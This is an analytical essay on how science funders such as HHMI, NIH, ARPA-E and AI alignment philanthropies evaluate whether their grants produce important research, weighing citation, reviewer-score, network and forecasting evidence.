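Investigators also appeared to change direction. Their papers had newer keywords than the prizewinners', their keywords changed more after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that HHMI had led its scientists to explore new lines of research.

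They put particular weight on the flops. A patron that merely picked brilliant people and took the credit would expect more hits, they argued, but not more failures. Their own numbers weaken this argument. If all papers rose by 39 per cent and flops by 35 per cent, the share of papers that flopped was

1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97

of what it would have been, or practically unchanged. Scientists who simply wrote more papers, with the same odds of failure on each, would have produced the same increase. The share of hits did rise, by about 41 per cent on the larger estimate (1.96 ÷ 1.39). So the Investigators' papers got better on average, which is good news for HHMI, but riskier work should also have raised the share of failures.

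### Ricón's doubts

Ricón thought the 96 per cent figure too good to be true and was surprised to find no attempt to challenge it among more than 400 works citing the paper. He pointed out that the figure came from the weighted method, which the economists considered more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. Their other method gave 43 per cent, which is still a large effect. The paper reports both numbers, so the exaggeration comes mostly from people who quote only the larger one.

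He also noticed that the prizewinners produced fewer top papers after the date of comparison and that the paper did not explain why. This matters because a decline in the comparison group raises the estimated effect of HHMI funding. Suppose both groups start with 2 top papers a year, then the Investigators rise to 3 while the prizewinners fall to 1.5. The estimated effect would be a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2), although the Investigators' output rose by only half.

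Ricón suspected that luck explained the decline. He compared it to choosing fund managers by their returns over the past five years. Some of the best performers are skilled and others have been lucky, but their records look the same, and the lucky ones later fall back. If HHMI's panels can tell the two apart because they interview people and know the field, and the weighting formula cannot, then the comparison group will contain more of the lucky ones and HHMI's money will seem to have caused the gap. The formula explained only 16 per cent of the variation in who became an Investigator, and Ricón doubted that the rest was random.

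The paper partly answers this objection. Before the Investigators were appointed, the prizewinners were much like them in their topics and in the range of journals that cited them. Similar people, and sometimes the same people, had chosen both groups, so HHMI's panels were unlikely to be much better at spotting scientists who were "itching to branch out". Universities also nominated candidates at the time, and each had very few places, so bold scientists could not put themselves forward. Ricón replied that a university that knew what HHMI liked would nominate bold people anyway. The economists conceded that they could not rule out subtler selection. Records of nominees who narrowly missed appointment would allow a closer comparison, as records of finalists did for the Markey Trust.

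HHMI's prestige may also have raised the citation counts. Grant, in *The HHMI Bump*, describes a study of more than 3,600 papers by 424 Investigators and an equal number by other scientists. Papers that Investigators had published just before their appointment, which HHMI's money could not have improved, drew 12 per cent more citations than expected. A small bump like this can move many papers over a high threshold. Very high citation counts tend to follow a rule in which the share of papers with more than *x* citations falls roughly in proportion to 1/*x*². If every paper gains 12 per cent, the number above a fixed bar rises by

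1.12² − 1 ≈ 25 per cent.

If the bump applied equally to everything Investigators wrote afterward, prestige alone could explain more than half of the 43 per cent effect but only about a quarter of the 96 per cent effect. The bump was larger for papers in lower-profile journals, so this calculation probably overstates the bump's effect on already famous papers.

The evidence on research direction seems weaker than the evidence on hits. Ricón calculated that the change in the age of keywords was about 0.027 years, or ten days, and the method less exposed to earlier trends found no statistically significant change. The wider range of citing journals is better evidence, though a more famous author may be cited in more fields without changing topic.

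Azoulay has said it is unclear whether HHMI's model would work on a larger scale. The paper studied 73 people whom HHMI judged to be the best in the country, which is weak evidence about the next 1,000. The contrast with NIH is also smaller today than it was in the study. The economists pooled NIH grants from 1960 to 2002 and described the typical cycle as three years, but Ricón found that fewer than a tenth of these grants now run for three years or less. Some HHMI scientists also receive NIH funding. Feng Zhang, who became an Investigator in 2018, won ordinary NIH grants in 2019 and 2020.

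The evidence supports a real effect, but a smaller one than people usually quote. The plainer estimate of 43 per cent still partly reflects prestige and probably HHMI's skill in choosing people. Even a quarter more top papers from people already at the top of their field would be valuable, though it might not be worth $11 million a person.

The table of ratios also shows a benefit that the estimates miss. HHMI investigators began with a third more NIH funding than the prizewinners and ended with about a fifth less. HHMI's money partly replaced public money, which NIH could then give to other researchers.

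### The Pioneer Award

NIH tried something similar in 2004, after complaints that its reviewers had become too cautious. The Director's Pioneer Award gives a scientist $500,000 a year in research costs for five years and does not require a project budget. At NIH's request, *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) compared the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with several other groups, including one from HHMI.

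| Comparison group | How the Pioneers compared on measures of impact |
|---|---|
| 35 ordinary NIH grants, matched on the grantee's record and research area | As well or better |
| 30 randomly drawn sets of ordinary grants, each costing as much as all the Pioneer awards | Fewer papers, but as well or better on citations and journal rank |
| 30 finalists who did not win | As well or better |
| 39 Investigators whom HHMI appointed in 2005 | As well or worse |

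Besides using citations, the evaluators recruited 94 experts to rate each scientist's five best papers for impact and innovation. The Pioneers' lower-quartile rating was about level with the upper-quartile rating of the matched grantees. HHMI's Investigators scored somewhat higher still, and the experts judged that less of their work was close to medical use and more of it depended on difficult or unproven techniques.

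The ranking is consistent with the idea that more money and freedom produce better science, but it is equally consistent with other explanations. Pioneers received about twice as much money as ordinary grantees and also had more freedom, so we can't tell whether the money or the freedom mattered. The Pioneer grants led to 518 papers and the matched grants to 295, about 76 per cent more papers for about twice the money. HHMI's Investigators had more money than the Pioneers, could renew their support and were younger. The two studies are not entirely independent, because Azoulay advised the evaluators.

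Each random set of grants contained two or three times as many grants as the Pioneer programme for the same cost. The evaluators judged that the Pioneers had at least as much impact. Ricón read their charts less favorably because the Pioneers' total citations were lower than those of most of the random sets, although the Pioneers' most-cited papers did better. A funder looking for a few exceptional results might prefer the Pioneers, but one trying to enlarge a field would have to weigh against them the additional laboratories and students that the larger number of grants supported.

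The finalists should have been the best comparison group, as in the Markey evaluation, but NIH's way of choosing winners made the comparison less useful. Reviewers sometimes turned down excellent scientists because NIH already supported their work or probably would. The finalists may therefore have been as able as the winners but had safer ideas, which would explain part of the gap between the two groups' results.

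In an earlier evaluation of the award, about 80 per cent of unsuccessful applicants had pursued their idea at least in part, with other grants or without funding, and 24 per cent had pursued it in full. The award therefore seldom determined whether people tried an idea, and more often affected how far they got. Of the 21 winners in the evaluation, 7 had changed their plans and 6 thought their project had failed. Ricón took the failures as a healthy sign, since a programme meant for risky work should have some. No comparable figure exists for ordinary grantees, so it is hard to say whether 6 of 21 is a high rate.

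### Longer grants and who uses them

HHMI and the Pioneer Award both give long, large and flexible grants, so neither can show the effect of length alone. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), the economists Myers and Tham tried to separate length from size by asking professors what research they would do under hypothetical grants. They report that larger and longer grants made professors care less about speed, but that a longer grant had almost no effect, on average, on their willingness to take risks. The professors also valued extra money far more than extra time.

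The average hid a large difference between people. Tenured professors were more willing to take risks when a grant was longer, and their response was about 10 percentage points stronger than that of untenured professors for each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the grant's length. HHMI's move from five years to seven was an increase of

ln(7/5) ≈ 0.34,

so it would separate the two groups by only about 3.4 points. Myers and Tham thought that longer grants probably encourage risk only in people who already have the job security, reputation or resources that come with tenure. They saw this as consistent with the results for HHMI, whose Investigators had all three.

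These were answers to a survey, and people may behave differently with real money. Other surveys have the same weakness. Fast Grants, a fund that made quick decisions about Covid research from 2020, asked its grantees what they would do without the constraints of ordinary funding. Of those who answered, 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly, for example by taking on more ambitious programmes. That shows how constrained scientists feel, but not whether their work would be better without the constraints.

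Long grants also have a drawback that these surveys cannot measure. Vilkkumaa and colleagues, in a 2015 model that Ricón discusses, found that a funder looking for breakthroughs should start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early, which is nearly the opposite of HHMI's approach. Ricón objected that the model treats the supply of ideas as fixed. Scientists propose what they expect a funder to support, so someone who expects a decision in eighteen months will not propose a problem that takes ten years. Stopping projects early is probably better than HHMI's approach if early results are informative, and probably worse if they are not.

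Funders have wasted some chances to find out whether long grants lead to better science. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research ran seven-year Foundation Grants that took about $100 million of a $600 million annual budget, then ended them because the money had gone unequally to men and women, to different research areas and to different universities. Those reasons may have been enough to end the programme, but Ricón could find no analysis of whether the grants had improved the science. The institutes apparently learned nothing about long grants, even though they had thousands of ordinary grantees for comparison.

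### Proven people and new fields

None of these studies measured whether a field grew. Azoulay and colleagues followed scientists, so a new line of research counted the same whether or not other laboratories took it up. The closest measure was the number of trainees who went on to win early-career prizes. The average Investigator trained about five times as many of them as the average scientist in the comparison group. Part of that difference is a second kind of selection, since ambitious students seek out famous laboratories, and the economists thought students who liked exploring were probably choosing HHMI laboratories. The prizes may also have favored students from such laboratories, for the reason Miller gave about HHMI appointments. Still, a funder trying to build a field should care more about this number than about citations, because students go on to fill the field's posts.

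HHMI's selection criteria are hard for anyone in a very young field to meet. When Azoulay and colleagues described the process, selectors looked for an important paper written without a mentor and treated a federal grant as a sign that a candidate could run a laboratory. Today, applicants need seven years in an independent faculty post. A new field may have no posts, no federal grants and few people who can recognize an important paper. Max Delbrück could not have met these criteria when the Rockefeller Foundation began supporting him in 1937.

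The deletion test also works less well there. In a crowded field it picks out scientists who ask questions that others would not, but in a field of twenty people nearly everyone is asking a question that nobody else would answer soon, even if it is not worth answering. The test then no longer separates good grantees from poor ones. Reviewers have to judge how much the question matters without much help from the record, because the most novel papers often take years to gain recognition.

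HHMI can persuade an established scientist to move into a young field. Stern writes that HHMI expects Investigators to lead research fields into new areas, and a tenured professor with seven years of funding can get through two poor years while learning a new subject. HHMI's prestige may also help. The citation boost for new Investigators was larger when their papers were in new areas of research, so the appointment seems to have drawn attention to subjects that other scientists might have ignored.

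The finding about tenure suggests that longer grants alone would do less for the younger people a new field mostly depends on, who may need a secure post before they can use the extra time. HHMI now accepts some of them earlier. Its Freeman Hrabowski Scholars programme, which pays early-career faculty in much the same way as Investigators, has since 2026 taken candidates from two years before they seek a faculty post until seven years after, according to HHMI. NIH has gone further by offering posts itself. Through *Generation Discovery*, it plans to hire 100 early-career scientists over three years to run laboratories inside the agency, promising that they can "get off the grant treadmill". If NIH records which candidates narrowly miss selection and follows both them and the scientists it hires for ten years, it could produce a better test of funding people than any HHMI has had.

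## Whether early signs predict later importance

Before a grant starts, a funder can look at reviewers' scores. While the work is under way, it can ask its staff how each project is going, and once papers appear, it can count citations and see who is working with whom. Researchers have tested all of these early signals, though mostly in established fields and often by comparing them with later citations, which are only a rough measure of importance.

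### Reviewers' scores

The largest test used grants from NIH, which sends each application to a committee of scientists in the field. The committee's score becomes a percentile from 0 (the best) to 100, and NIH funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of 137,215 standard project grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on them.

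Scores might predict success only because well-known scientists get both good scores and many citations. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and allowed for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, experience and universities. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their usual spread, was about 10 points. A grant with a score that much worse could expect

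1 − *e*^(−0.0158 × 10.17) ≈ 15 per cent

fewer citations. It could also expect 14 per cent fewer patents and 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent. Before the economists allowed for the applicants' records, the gap in citations was about 20 per cent, so the reviewers had evidently noticed something that a CV would not show. "They do on average have a clue" is roughly how the economist Lars Lefgren put it to Science News, in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*.

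Individual grants varied far more than this average. The mean grant drew 291 citations, so 15 per cent is about 43 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. Suppose a patron makes 100 grants and manages to improve every score by 10 points. It would gain about 4,300 citations, but luck alone typically moves the total for 100 grants by

√100 × 574 = 5,740.

NIH makes thousands of grants a year and would benefit from an edge in predicting which work will become important, but a funder with 100 grants could not tell whether it had one.

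Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had scored 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. When a grant with above-average citations was compared with one with below-average citations, the more cited grant had the better score 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations, and 17 per cent of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations. Only grants in the best two percentiles clearly outperformed the rest.

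The two analyses disagree less than their titles suggest, because a small average effect can be real and still be almost useless for choosing between two good proposals. Fang and colleagues probably made the scores look a little less predictive than they are, because they did not adjust for the year of the grant and so mixed older grants, which had longer to collect citations, with newer ones. Even the success of the top 2 per cent is ambiguous. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, points out that reviewers may recognize excellent proposals, or that prestige may attract both good scores and citations.

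Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs the reviews, raised a more basic objection in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015). They argued that studies of funded grants alone cannot properly test reviewers. Nearly all funded grants have good scores, so this is like asking whether height helps in basketball by studying only professionals. The few with poor scores are not typical either, because NIH staff saw some reason to fund them, and staff also ask applicants to fix problems that reviewers found. Such studies therefore show how well scores rank the funded grants, but not how many good proposals the reviewers turned away.

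About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's data received funding despite scores worse than 50, and these did better than their scores predicted. This is weak evidence that programme officers chose the exceptions well.

Funders starting a field may also have few qualified reviewers to consult, and those reviewers may disagree about what matters. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Tom Stafford, who has analysed reviewers' scores, contrasts this with guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower, where the average of many guesses approaches the true height. He found an irreducible level of disagreement among reviewers of research proposals, apparently because they were judging different things. Adding reviewers then makes the average score steadier, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

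### Citations that arrive late

Once a grant has produced papers, a funder can count their citations. For most papers, early citations are a fair guide to later ones. But some papers get delayed recognition, meaning that other scientists take unusually long to start citing them, and these exceptions matter more to a funder of new fields.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested whether this happens to novel work, using 1,056,936 research articles from 2001 in all disciplines. They treated novelty as a new combination of existing knowledge and looked for it in each paper's reference list. A paper made a new combination if it was the first ever to cite two particular journals together. Some pairs are harder to bring together than others, so they weighted each new pair by how differently the two journals are usually cited:

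novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a paper is the first to cite an X-ray physics journal alongside an embryology journal, with a similarity of 0.1, and the first to cite two neighboring chemistry journals together, with a similarity of 0.9. Its novelty is (1 − 0.1) + (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, and 0.9 of that comes from the first pair. Papers in the top 1 per cent of their field on this measure counted as highly novel.

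Highly novel papers were a gamble, with citations that varied more than those of other papers. They were less likely than other papers to be among the most-cited 1 per cent during the first three years after publication, but more likely in the long run. Wang and colleagues also found that such papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected, so a patron who judged them by early citations or by journal would have undervalued them. The measure misses some novelty, since a radical idea with conventional references would score zero, but it picks up the kind of combination that a patron like Warren Weaver funded when he paid to bring physics into biology.

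A three-year count is also a poor signal for a simpler reason: a new field has few people to cite anything. Imagine that 20 papers appear in a field in its first year, that output grows by 50 per cent a year, and that one paper in five cites a certain founding paper. After three years the founding paper has

0.2 × (20 + 30 + 45) = 19 citations.

A paper that founds a large field might have 19 citations after three years and about 3,500 after fifteen, so a funder who checks at three years sees about half of one per cent of the fifteen-year total. In a field that stays at 20 papers a year, a similar paper would have 12 citations after three years and 60 after fifteen. The difference between 19 and 12 could easily be due to chance, even though only the first paper founded a large field.

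A three-year citation count also starts only when a paper is published. If a grant's first important paper appears two years after the money, the count is ready in year five, after most renewal decisions. Prestige can also distort the count, as it did when scientists became Howard Hughes investigators and papers they had already written were cited more.

### When scattered groups join up

A funder could instead look at how the people in a field are connected. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) traced eight fields from their beginnings. They included string theory, quantum computing, research on prions (the infectious proteins behind diseases such as scrapie in sheep), and cold fusion, the discredited claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature.

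For each field, they drew a network linking any two authors who have written a paper together in that field. Two authors belong to the same component if a chain of co-authors connects them. The signal is the share of authors in the largest component, which network scientists call a giant component when it includes most of the field.

Suppose twelve authors are in four groups of three, and each group has written one paper. Then three more papers appear, each by two people from different groups.

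| | Papers | Average co-authors per author | Share of authors in the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups | 4 | 2.0 | 25% |
| A paper joins the first two groups | 5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Another joins the third | 6 | 2.3 | 75% |
| Another joins the fourth | 7 | 2.5 | 100% |

The field has the same number of people, and authors have only 0.5 more co-authors on average, but four separate groups of co-authors have joined into one. A funder that counted newcomers would have missed this change.

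In the successful fields, authors gained more co-authors as the field grew, and eventually a giant component formed. *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), a report on the same project, gives the rates. Each time research on cosmic inflation, a theory of the early universe, doubled in size, the average author's number of co-authors rose by about 30 per cent. For prions the rise was about 9 per cent. For cold fusion it was roughly zero, and no giant component formed among the field's 1,637 authors and 871 publications. The cold fusion result is the best one for this signal, because a count of papers after the Utah experiments of 1989 would have shown a boom.

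*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) reports that separate groups of co-authors often joined into one connected network while their field was still small.

| Field | Authors when the groups joined up | Authors by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Prions and scrapie | 61 | 14,620 (2005) |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 7,518 (2005) |
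| String theory | 915 | 25,022 (2005) |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 333,990 (2010) |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 36,984 (2009) |

The researchers suggest that policymakers could use the transition as a signal that a topic has become a field, but it is doubtful that policymakers could have done so at the time. The researchers collected the early papers decades later, with search terms that experts in the mature field had checked. Their prion data start in 1960, but nobody used the word "prion" until 1982. The 2008 report concedes that finding a new field's first papers without knowing its later history is "probably impossible".

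The choice of search terms also changes the result. The 2008 report counted 30,521 publications on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, while the 2015 paper counted only 13,500 up to 2011. For H5N1 influenza, the counts up to those same years were 604 and 86,885, an increase that surely reflects a different search more than a surge of research.

The signal also came late in quantum computing. The data go back to 1967, but the field had no common framework until 1994 or 1995, when new algorithms showed what a quantum computer might do. Its network became denser only after that. By then, anyone who understood the algorithms already knew that the field mattered, so the denser network mainly confirmed it.

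The measure is more useful to a funder that has already chosen its field and keeps a list of the people in it. With 60 or 100 names, a programme officer could map the network every year and see whether groups were starting to work together. The officer would have to discount links the funder had paid for. Many Rockefeller grants put a physicist and a biologist on the same project, which would have linked their groups in the network even if they shared no ideas.

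In a larger test, Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, used software to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, researchers went all the way from scattered groups to a dense giant component. In 17 they got partway, and in 9 they showed little or no sign of joining. Most of these topics were ordinary, healthy parts of physics, and ten of the experimental ones did form large components when Citron and Way used a database that covered them better. A missing giant component may therefore mean only that papers are missing from the database, or that people in the field seldom collaborate between laboratories.

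The result also depends on treating collaborations as permanent. When Citron and Way removed links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, giant components in some topics formed much more slowly or not at all. Cold fusion is still the only failed field in these studies, so they cannot establish how often the signal would give a false alarm.

### How ARPA-E's managers rated their projects

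None of these signals reflects what a programme officer learns by following a project closely. At ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modelled on DARPA, programme directors met each team every quarter and rated its project green (on track), yellow (behind, but able to recover) or red (possibly unable to recover). The directors are technical experts who serve for about three years. They could change a project's milestones, budget or length, or end it.

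The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports how the ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If a project's next rating depended only on its current one, applying the table four times would give its chances a year ahead. A red project still running by then would have a 26 per cent chance of being red, compared with 7 per cent for a green project. A red rating therefore helped predict later trouble, but about three quarters of red projects would have recovered within the year. A rule that ended every project after one red quarter would have stopped many that later got back on track. The directors ended only 25 of 440 projects early, and 22 of those were red at the end.

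A rating could also improve without the research improving, because directors often changed the milestones. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or removed. These changes were often sensible, since a team may learn that its original target was wrong, but they make a green rating harder to interpret.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study how directors acted on their judgements. Directors often changed projects, especially their length, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that they shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. The directors may have correctly spotted the weaker projects, or a team that plans for three years and stops after two may have less to show than a team that planned for two.

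ARPA-E collected reviewers' scores but let directors ignore them when first choosing projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that about half of the funded projects would have been rejected on scores alone. On average, these projects did as well as the others on short-term measures such as papers and patents. Directors favored proposals on which reviewers disagreed, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

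This fits the evidence from NIH's rare exceptions and suggests that an informed officer can find good proposals that rank low on average score. It does not show that the reviewers were wrong about the rest, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

The ratings are some evidence that short terms of office do little harm. Seventy per cent of ARPA-E projects changed director at least once, and these were no more likely than the others to end early or finish with a red rating. But the new director usually gave the final rating, and a project of two or three years may need less institutional memory than a field does.

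The studies stop at short-term results, so it is unknown whether the ratings predict later importance, and short-term results may be a poor guide to it. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* describes a study which found that energy start-ups with ARPA-E funding patented at about twice the rate of similar companies but did no better as businesses. An agency spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew from university research. If the finding holds, a funder that judged the programme by patents would have expected too much of these companies.

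### Forecasts from language models

A language model could in principle judge a proposal before anyone has done the work. In *From Words to Worth* (2025), Penghai Zhao and colleagues trained one to estimate a new paper's later impact from its title and abstract. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested a related skill in 2024, predicting an experiment's result. They gave models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81 per cent of the time and the scientists 63 per cent, but predicting a result is different from predicting whether the work will be important.

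Forecasts of importance are hard to test fairly. A model trained on text up to 2025 can draw on information about which papers from 2010 became famous, even if the test shows it only the abstracts. A fair test needs papers published after the model's training data ends, and researchers must then wait to see which ones prove important. If they wait only three years, they reward the model for predicting early citations, and it may learn to underrate highly novel papers that are important but get few citations at first. A funder could start collecting evidence now by recording a model's forecast for every applicant, including those the funder rejects, and checking the forecasts ten years later.

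### Ranking the signals

| Signal | When a patron can see it | How well it predicts later importance |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores | Before the grant | Weakly, and barely better than chance among the best 20 per cent |
| A programme officer's choice against the scores | Before the grant | At least as well as scores in the short term, but untested in the long term |
| A language model's forecast | Before the grant | Not yet known |
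| Managers' ratings | Within a few months | Well for the next quarter, but untested after the project ends |
| Citations over three years | About five years after the grant | Fairly well for ordinary work, badly for highly novel work |
| Groups joining into one network | When the field has perhaps 60 to several thousand authors, sometimes decades after its first papers | Best at telling a real field from a false one, but on the evidence of one failure |

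The network ranks first as a predictor of whether a field will matter, though it mostly confirms what experts in the field already know. Three-year citations rank second for conventional work, but for highly novel papers they rank below reviewers' scores because they can predict the wrong outcome. Managers' ratings are the most useful signal for running a project, since they arrive while the patron can still act on them. Nobody has yet followed enough projects for long enough to rank these ratings, officers' exceptions or language models as predictors of importance.

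## How AI alignment funders have judged their grants, 2015 to 2026

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes work on avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI systems under human control. Most funders report their spending under AI safety, which also covers subjects such as computer security, so their totals are higher than what they spend on alignment alone.

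The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

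Smaller funders mostly support people at the start of a project. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until it announced its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which housed it. Manifund (2026), a platform that gives individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement (regranting), reports a total of $5.2 million for AI safety since 2023.

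AI companies do much of their alignment research in-house and fund some outside work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023. Britain has two public programmes. The Alignment Project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. *Safeguarded AI* describes the other, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Britain modelled partly on DARPA.

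These funders have had little time to see results. If Coefficient Giving reaches $1 billion in 2026, about two thirds of what it has committed since the start of 2024 will be less than a year old. Much alignment research aims to prevent failures in AI systems that do not exist yet, and evaluators will have no record of the failures it prevents.

### What Open Philanthropy took from history

Before its spending grew, Open Philanthropy looked to older fields for guidance. Muehlhauser picked cases that resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and had usable written histories. He concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. He also found that fields varied widely in who funded them, how actively the funders steered, and how much of the growth came from outside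 events.

A funder could use his first conclusion to decide what to fund, but not to check whether the grants worked. He also found many of his candidates in published collections of philanthropic case studies, which probably include more successes than failures. He thought that even in bioethics, the funders mostly did the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much effect they had. A less lucky funder that did the same things might wrongly conclude that its methods were bad.

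The American conservative legal movement is the case most relevant to evaluation. A small group of funders criticised their joint strategy, changed it and then succeeded. The case shows that self-criticism can help, but not how to tell a strategy that is failing from one that is working slowly.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had set out a theory of failure in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. The expected result is the same, since

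0.1 × 5,000 = 500,

so a funder who cares only about expected good has no reason to prefer the safe grant. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves, and he was willing to make grants that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill.

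The obvious objection is that he chose the examples because they succeeded. He replied in a footnote that the pool was not huge, since each donor was probably on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This only partly answers the objection, because a small pool of donors could still have funded many failed projects for each success. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study to find out how many failed.

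Karnofsky's argument also makes a poor record hard to interpret. Suppose each grant has a 10 per cent chance of a great success at one fund and a 2 per cent chance at another. The better fund would have no great success in ten grants 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the worse fund 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). Ten failures in a row should therefore make an observer only a little more suspicious. A funder could defend a much longer run of failures by saying that successes take decades.

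His essay is more useful for deciding whether to make a grant. He wanted a well-informed staff member to be excited about someone few others appreciated. He was also wary of projects that suited another funder, because the grant might only bring the work forward slightly, or pay for something the other funder had rejected for good reason. Weaver's officers at the Rockefeller Foundation had asked much the same question.

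Karnofsky also admitted that his staff were often friends with the people best placed to advise them or to receive grants, which could create an "echo chamber". He asked staff to disclose such ties to decision-makers, look for opposing views and consult colleagues who had no ties, but he thought avoiding these grants altogether would mean missing too many good opportunities.

Coefficient Giving makes the argument more cautiously in the current version, *Hits-Based Giving*. It expects many grants to perform about as well as predicted, and it warns that its staff probably overestimate a grant's value more often than they underestimate it. The disappointments it names include a push for pandemic funding that mostly never came through and malaria research that has not yet saved lives, but none involves AI.

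### Forecasts that staff scored themselves

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016. For example, an officer recommending a grant could predict a 70 per cent chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year, and later mark the prediction true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviewed the results across all the subjects the foundation funded, not just AI.

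Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had marked 743 true or false, left 115 unassessed and not yet got to 487. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, and the staff averaged 0.217. A forecaster who gave every event a 68 per cent chance, and was right about that, would do about as well:

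0.68 × 0.32² + 0.32 × 0.68² ≈ 0.218.

The staff's forecasts were therefore better than chance, but not by much. Their probabilities were mostly about right, except that events they had rated more than 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. That group contained only eight predictions. Prieto suggested that staff had trouble separating likely events from unlikely ones because they spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts.

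The officer who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have scored unclear cases generously. About half the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13 per cent were for four years ahead or more.

An accurate forecast also doesn't make a grant a good one. An officer might correctly predict that a mediocre group will hire three people. Some forecasts gave an 80 per cent chance that the foundation would want to renew a grant, or a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert would rate the work "very good". These tested only whether the foundation and its advisers would still like what they had chosen. Such forecasts can reveal disappointment, which is useful, but they can't reveal a mistake that the foundation and its advisers all share.

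### Twenty-three grants from a small fund

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021), an outsider, rated the fund's grants from two rounds that had ended at least two years earlier. He searched the web and two discussion forums for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
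|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent. He found that disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48 per cent) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 per cent of the money. Excluding the six grants with little information raises the rate to 11 out of 17, or 65 per cent.

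Those six grants made up more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to count such projects as failures, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. A web search partly measures how much people publicise their work, so a careful researcher who published little could look the same as one who did nothing.

Sempere's two published examples show how much judgement a rating takes. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which is hard to measure. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he would probably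 have made some videos without the grant.

The other example was a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser said the grant had kept the centre open until it could support itself. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, although the case for its impact seemed to him much the same as three years earlier. That rating is weak evidence of value if the expectation was modest.

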